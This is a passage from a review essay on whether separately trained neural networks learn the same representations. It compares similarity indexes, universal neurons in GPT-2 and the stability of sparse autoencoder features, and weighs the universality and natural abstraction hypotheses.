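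The linear score was always the highest, but only slightly above the rotation score, so allowing stretching and shearing adds little once rotation has lined the layers up. The matching score was clearly lower, so some of the mismatch between single units in deep layers must come from features spread over different units. This helps answer the question that Li and colleagues left open. The linear score also fell with depth, so spread-out features can't explain all of the mismatch.

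Kapoor and colleagues also measured pairs of untrained networks, which scored lower than trained pairs on all three measures. Training raised the average rotation score by 145% in the first half of the layers and by 494% in the second half. In the very first layers, similarity changed little and sometimes fell. Even with random weights, these layers compute something close to a linear function of the image, so a simple map already aligns them well.

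To test for a privileged basis, they rotated one network's activations at random and matched the units again. If the original axes had no special status, the score would stay the same. The table gives the lowest and highest matching scores among each network's convolutional layers.

| Network | Original axes | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.202 to 0.721 | 0.154 to 0.581 |
| ResNet50 | 0.225 to 0.791 | 0.143 to 0.739 |
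| VGG16 | 0.288 to 0.746 | 0.181 to 0.599 |
| VGG19 | 0.292 to 0.799 | 0.171 to 0.562 |

Rotation almost always lowered the score, so the units' own axes do recur across networks to some extent. The rotated scores also serve as a baseline. In ResNet18's highest-scoring layer, matching against arbitrary axes still gives a correlation of up to 0.581, so a large part of a good matching score can come from similar geometry and the freedom to choose the best pairs. Rotation lowered the score less in networks trained on CIFAR-100, and not at all in vision transformers. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that this is because transformers use a smoother nonlinearity than the ReLU, and often have none in the layer before the output.

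The rotation score rose mostly in the first epoch, the first full pass through the training data, long before accuracy peaked. They conclude that the images and the architecture drive convergence more than the finished solution to the task does. But an ImageNet epoch covers more than a million labelled images, so a network has already learned a good deal about the task by the end of it. Networks trained without labels also converged mostly in the first epoch, which is better evidence for their conclusion.

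The agreement also depends on the test images. On 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with inverted colours, the early layers stayed about as similar as before, but the deeper layers became less similar. Similarity in the deep layers tended to be lowest on the sets where the networks were least accurate.

### Do networks converge to the same axes?

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, had earlier concluded that networks do not converge to a single basis. They matched units between pairs of ResNet-20 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, at up to 32 times the standard width. Widening the networks hardly changed the average correlation between matched units, although it made averaging the networks' weights work better. At all but the narrowest widths, pairs of untrained networks matched better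 than pairs of trained ones.

In another experiment, Brown and colleagues applied a random rotation to a trained layer before its nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the layers after it. The later layers could not undo the rotation. When the researchers repeated this on successive layers, the error rose about as much as if those layers had kept their random starting weights. So the axes matter to a network's performance, but different networks can learn different sets of useful axes. When two networks shared just their first two blocks of layers, the units in their remaining layers matched much better, which suggests that the axes of later layers partly depend on those of earlier ones.

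Most of this is compatible with the rotation test, because trained networks' axes can match better than random ones and still be far from identical. But the results for untrained networks conflict. Width may be part of the reason, since a wide untrained layer has many random filters and therefore more chances of a close match. The two studies also used different architectures and images, however, and neither isolates the cause.

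An average over all units can also hide a well-matched minority. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) introduces a method that lets some units stay unmatched. It builds on Khosla and Williams's soft-matching distance, which can split a unit's match among several partners and so compare layers of different sizes. The new method matches only a fraction s of the total, and s is set at the point where including more units starts to make the match sharply worse.

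In one simulation, a network contained all 100 units of a reference network plus 60 units of pure noise, while a second network shared only 80 of the 100. Ordinary soft matching scored the second network as more similar to the reference (0.415 versus 0.339) because it requires every unit to be matched, including the noise. Partial matching, which can leave units unmatched, correctly scored the first network higher (0.715 versus 0.645). In two ResNet-18 classifiers trained from different seeds, the units in the best-matched tenth of pairs responded most strongly to nearly identical synthetic images, while those in the worst-matched tenth responded most strongly to visibly different ones. A random rotation lowered the score at every value of s, even among the best-matched units.

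### Why the results differ

The studies seem to disagree largely because each index measures something different. The table compares a layer of two uncorrelated, equally strong units with four altered versions of it. The subspace column gives the share of units in the largest match at a tolerance of 0.3.

| Altered layer | Matching | CCA | SVCCA | CKA | Subspace match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
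| Second unit ten times weaker | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Second unit unrelated and ten times weaker | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 50% |
| Noise added, so that each unit correlates at 0.9 with its original | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0% |

No two indexes rank the four cases the same way. SVCCA gives a perfect score in the third case because its 99% variance cutoff removes the unrelated unit, which holds just under 1% of the variance. The last case shows how Wang and colleagues could find almost no similarity in layers that score as similar on other indexes. If two trained networks differ by a rotation, some noise and a few weak directions of their own, they can score near 0 on one index and near 1 on another.

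## Is convergence evidence for universality and natural abstractions?

Two hypotheses go much further than these comparisons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed the universality hypothesis, that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. A circuit is a set of features plus the weights that connect them. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for instance, curve detectors get positive weights from earlier detectors of curves at similar angles and negative weights from detectors of curves facing the other way. If circuits are universal, other networks should have both the curve detectors and this wiring.

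Olah and colleagues cite the 2015 study, SVCCA and CKA as earlier evidence and call it "highly suggestive", but not definitive. Two units can correlate strongly and still detect different things. For example, one might detect fur texture and the other dogs' bodies. A better test would be to establish what a feature detects, then look for that feature and its connections in many networks. Olah and colleagues had not done this and describe their own evidence as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors of boundaries between fine and coarse patterns, in four architectures. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places. They suspected that the hypothesis was true, but did not know whether low-level features were typical of features in general. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah sounds more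 certain and says that the same features and circuits form even when the data and architecture differ.

The natural abstraction hypothesis covers any kind of learner, including people. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) claims that most physical systems affect distant things only through a small amount of information. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox takes only the gear's angle. In a box of bouncing balls, chaos soon wipes out all information about the initial state except the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. Wentworth also claims that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones. Wentworth cites no comparisons of trained networks and presents the hypothesis as an empirical claim that nobody yet had the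 tools to test.

So neither hypothesis was derived from the 2015 results. An argument from convergent learning to natural abstractions would need four premises:

1. Networks trained from different seeds share features.
2. The sharing extends to other architectures, training data and kinds of learner.
3. The structure of the world explains the sharing better than common data, architecture and training methods do.
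4. The shared features include human concepts.

Universality requires only the first two. Li and colleagues varied only the seed, so their results test just the claim about seeds, and they support it only partly.

### Neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons in five versions of GPT-2 trained from different seeds. They ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the models and recorded the neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. For each neuron in one model, they searched all layers of each of the other four models for the most correlated neuron.

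To allow for chance matches, they mixed each layer's neurons with a random matrix, which is roughly a rotation, and searched again. A neuron's score is its excess correlation:

excess correlation = average over the other four models of (best match among neurons − best match among mixed neurons)

A neuron counted as universal if its score was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family.

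Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold has no principled basis. It is also strict. A neuron whose best matches have an average correlation of 0.8 fails if the mixed neurons reach 0.35, because that baseline is subtracted first. Li and colleagues applied their threshold of 0.5 to the correlation itself, so the two studies' percentages are not comparable.

Comparing five models also helps separate reliable features from rare ones. On average, a neuron's best correlation was only 0.05 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one, so a neuron with a close match in one model tends to have one in all of them.

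The universal neurons are also mostly inactive but occasionally respond very strongly, as a detector of one specific thing would. The other neurons' inputs typically follow a rough bell curve. One universal neuron responds when the previous token contains a comma, another responds to medical text, and a third makes the model less likely to predict a number between 1700 and 2050.

Gurnee and colleagues kept the architecture and data fixed to get a rough upper limit on how many neurons would recur across models that differed more. That limit applies to single neurons, but language models often spread a feature over many neurons, so they could share far more features than neurons.

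### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover such spread-out features. It rewrites a layer's activations h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z gives the strength of each feature. The nonlinearity σ and training keep most of these strengths at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature contributes to the reconstruction ĥ. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible.

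Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seeds. They matched the features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two SAEs trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42% of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%.

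Both SAEs in each pair were applied to the same language model, so the 30% figure does not measure how many features two separately trained language models share. But it does make a mismatch between the SAEs of two different models hard to interpret, because two SAEs of a single model may differ about as much.

The overlap also depends on the SAE's design and training. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries reduced it and longer training increased it. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active per token, overlapped less than SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on feature activity. Many unshared features had clear interpretations, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single SAE probably misses some meaningful features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's activations but not a complete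 list of the features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a similar decoder direction. On average, about 75% did, though most features reappeared in either nearly every SAE or almost none. This average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match. One-to-one matching selected nearly the same features, so letting several features share a match doesn't explain the difference.

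The features that rarely reappeared also mattered less. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable feature to make up for their lower activity. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, while stable features more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

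However, the directions of these unstable features were concentrated in a region with fewer effective dimensions than the stable features occupied, and this region was similar in every SAE. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE did almost as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the SAEs often learn different axes for the same subspace. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about groups of units.

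The subspace's effective dimension is about 60% of the layer's total, so it would capture about 60% of the variance of unrelated directions by chance. The classifier's success on other SAEs is therefore more convincing than overlap alone. Even so, this finding is about how SAEs divide up one model's activations, and it doesn't show that separately trained models share the subspace.

### Comparisons across different models

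Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, did compare different language models. They ran the same text through two models and paired each SAE feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it most. They then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly, using SVCCA and a method that correlates the distances between features. These measures usually compare how two networks arrange inputs, but here they compared how the SAEs' decoder weights arrange features. A high score therefore means that features close together in one model have partners that are close together in the other.

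The scores were high for middle layers and well above those for random pairings. But Lan and colleagues had first removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and kept only pairs with a keyword in common among their top tokens. This filtering raised the scores considerably. The scores therefore apply only to features that already had a plausible partner, and they don't measure how many features lack one. The models in the main comparisons were also closely related, such as two sizes of Pythia or two generations of Gemma.

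Comparisons of whole layers provide wider evidence. In their literature review, Yamins and Nayebi describe a comparison of several dozen language models in which layers at the same relative depth tended to arrange inputs similarly. Other comparisons found that models from the same family were more alike than models from different families, and that lower layers agreed more across architectures than higher ones. Networks trained on images also show some agreement with networks trained on text. This agreement is the basis of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data converge because the data describe the same reality.

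Among learners for which there is much data, biological brains differ most from artificial networks. Weighted sums of a trained network's unit activations can predict brain responses to images, sounds and language, and networks that perform better at their tasks tend to predict these responses better. But Yamins and Nayebi note that untrained networks also often predict brain responses well above chance, so part of the match comes from the architecture.

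These results moderately support the claim that networks converge even when they differ in more than their random seed, as long as "the same" means that their representations arrange inputs similarly or are linearly related. The evidence that they learn matching features and circuits is much weaker.

### Do hard tasks force networks to agree?

Yamins and Nayebi offer a mathematical reason for convergence, which is that harder tasks have fewer solutions. They call this contravariance. Their theorem about kinks, described earlier, shows that if networks agree linearly at two adjacent layers, the units that the task uses must match one to one. The theorem doesn't explain why networks would agree linearly.

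Their second result, the zippering theorem, assumes linear agreement at only one late layer, but it also requires the earlier layers to be minimal, which roughly means that no unit is redundant. The proof starts at the late layer. Each network builds this layer from weighted sums of the units before it, so the same layer can be written as sums of network A's units or of network B's. If both sets of units are minimal, these sums can be equal only if they contain the same units, apart from exceptions that make up a negligible fraction of all possible weights. The units of the earlier layer must therefore match, and the argument repeats one layer further back.

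A version for approximate agreement gives a lower limit on the share of matching units in layer r:

share matched ≥ 1 − e² × (L_r × … × L_{s−1})² / ((1 − θ)² d)

Here e is the mismatch at the late layer s, d is the number of units in layer r, and θ is how accurate a match must be to count. Each L limits how much the mismatch can grow going back one layer. With 100 units, θ = 0.9, e = 0.1 and every L equal to 2, the theorem guarantees that at least 96% of units match one layer back, 84% two layers back and 36% three layers back, but it guarantees nothing four layers back. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these constants for real architectures, so nobody knows how far back the guarantee reaches in practice.

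It is also unclear whether real networks are close to minimal. They usually have far more weights than they need, but Yamins and Nayebi reply that the relevant measure is the share of a layer's units that the task requires. A network with many spare weights can still need most of its units. They expect the share to be moderate or high, partly because larger language models keep improving, which suggests that the added capacity is useful. They accept that measuring the share will take experiments, such as removing units or retraining narrower networks.

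Some results suggest that the share can be low on easier tasks. Raghu and colleagues cut one layer down to 25 directions, so it was probably much wider than its task required. This does not measure the share directly, because directions are not units.

GPT-2 is a harder case for the theory. Yamins and Nayebi argue that the units of a transformer's feed-forward layers should match across networks, while those of its residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, need not. They say Kapoor and colleagues found no privileged basis in vision transformers because such tests looked in the residual stream. But Gurnee and colleagues tested feed-forward neurons in GPT-2, and only 1% to 5% passed their threshold. The strict threshold accounts for some of the gap, but units that matched as exactly as the theorem describes would correlate almost perfectly. Either GPT-2 needs only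 a small share of its neurons, or models trained from different seeds don't agree closely enough for the theorem to apply.

Kapoor and colleagues found convergence in the first epoch, which is another difficulty. The theorems don't rule this out, since networks can become similar for more than one reason, but a theory about good solutions to hard tasks doesn't explain why it happens so early. Yamins and Nayebi cite the study as support because its matching scores were above chance. Their main text doesn't address the timing, and they leave the effects of learning dynamics to future work.

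### The world, the task or the data

Even if the theorems apply to real networks, they explain convergence by a shared task, which is not the same as the structure of the world. ImageNet's labels distinguish more than a hundred kinds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many units for dogs' heads and other dog features. If another ImageNet classifier has similar units, the labels are an obvious explanation.

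Comparing networks trained on different tasks is a better test. Yamins and Nayebi point out that image and text networks agree much less than networks trained on the same task. Even this weaker agreement may partly reflect human choices, because people decide what to photograph and what to write about. Agreement between learners with different goals and sensors, trained on data that people had not selected, would be stronger evidence.

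Theory gives some reason to expect the world to matter. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions but explain their observations with different hidden variables, and gives two conditions under which one agent's variable must be translatable into the other's. The variable must account for all the dependence between the observations, and it must be recoverable from different parts of them. Suppose a coin of unknown bias is flipped a thousand times. Once the bias is known, earlier flips don't help predict later ones. Any few hundred flips are also enough to estimate the bias, so it approximately meets both conditions.

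The paper proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee translation. It doesn't prove that trained networks represent such variables, but gives an intuitive argument that systems that have limited capacity or can't depend on any single input will often find them.

The conditions also depend on how the observations are divided up. Two thermometers in one room give correlated readings because both track the room's temperature. But if their errors are independent, bell-shaped and equally large, the average of the readings and the difference between them are independent, so someone who recorded those two numbers instead would find nothing in common between them. This is the rotation problem applied to the world. One answer is that the separate readings are the natural variables, because the thermometers are in different places and physical influence is local. That works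 well here, but physicists often describe a pair of objects by their centre of mass and separation, each of which depends on the positions of both objects.

The two hypotheses also require different kinds of agreement. Universality requires the same features, connected in the same ways, to recur across networks, so the shortage of matching neurons in GPT-2 counts against a strong version of it. The natural abstractions hypothesis requires only that learners keep roughly the same information in a form that can be translated, which networks could do without any matching units.

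### Are the shared features human concepts?

People can easily recognise some recurring features, including curves, medical text and groups of related phrases. Gerasimov and colleagues found that automatic explanations fitted stable features better than unstable ones. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so they would need many human concepts to predict it even if those concepts were a poor guide to the physical world.

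Human concepts also vary. Readers commenting on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* mentioned ancient cultures with no concept of zero, and traditional Polynesian navigators who track a reference island, sometimes an imaginary one, against the stars. One reader thought "tree" was a more plausible natural abstraction than "justice", which may depend on instincts specific to humans.

Wentworth replied that learners don't all have to use the same abstractions. People who have never seen snow, for example, may have no concept of it. He claims that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so two people who do have a concept of snow won't have slightly different ones. His evidence is that people can learn what a word means from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to seriously consider every slight variation in meaning. This is good evidence that people share expectations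 about concepts, but people also have similar brains, so it is weak evidence about other learners.

Neural networks could provide a more independent test. If abstractions are discrete, features in separately trained networks should either nearly match or clearly differ, with few in between. SAE features do tend to reappear almost always or almost never, but this has only been shown in repeated analyses of a single model. To run the same test on separately trained models, researchers would have to distinguish differences between the models from the disagreements that SAEs produce even when the model is the same.
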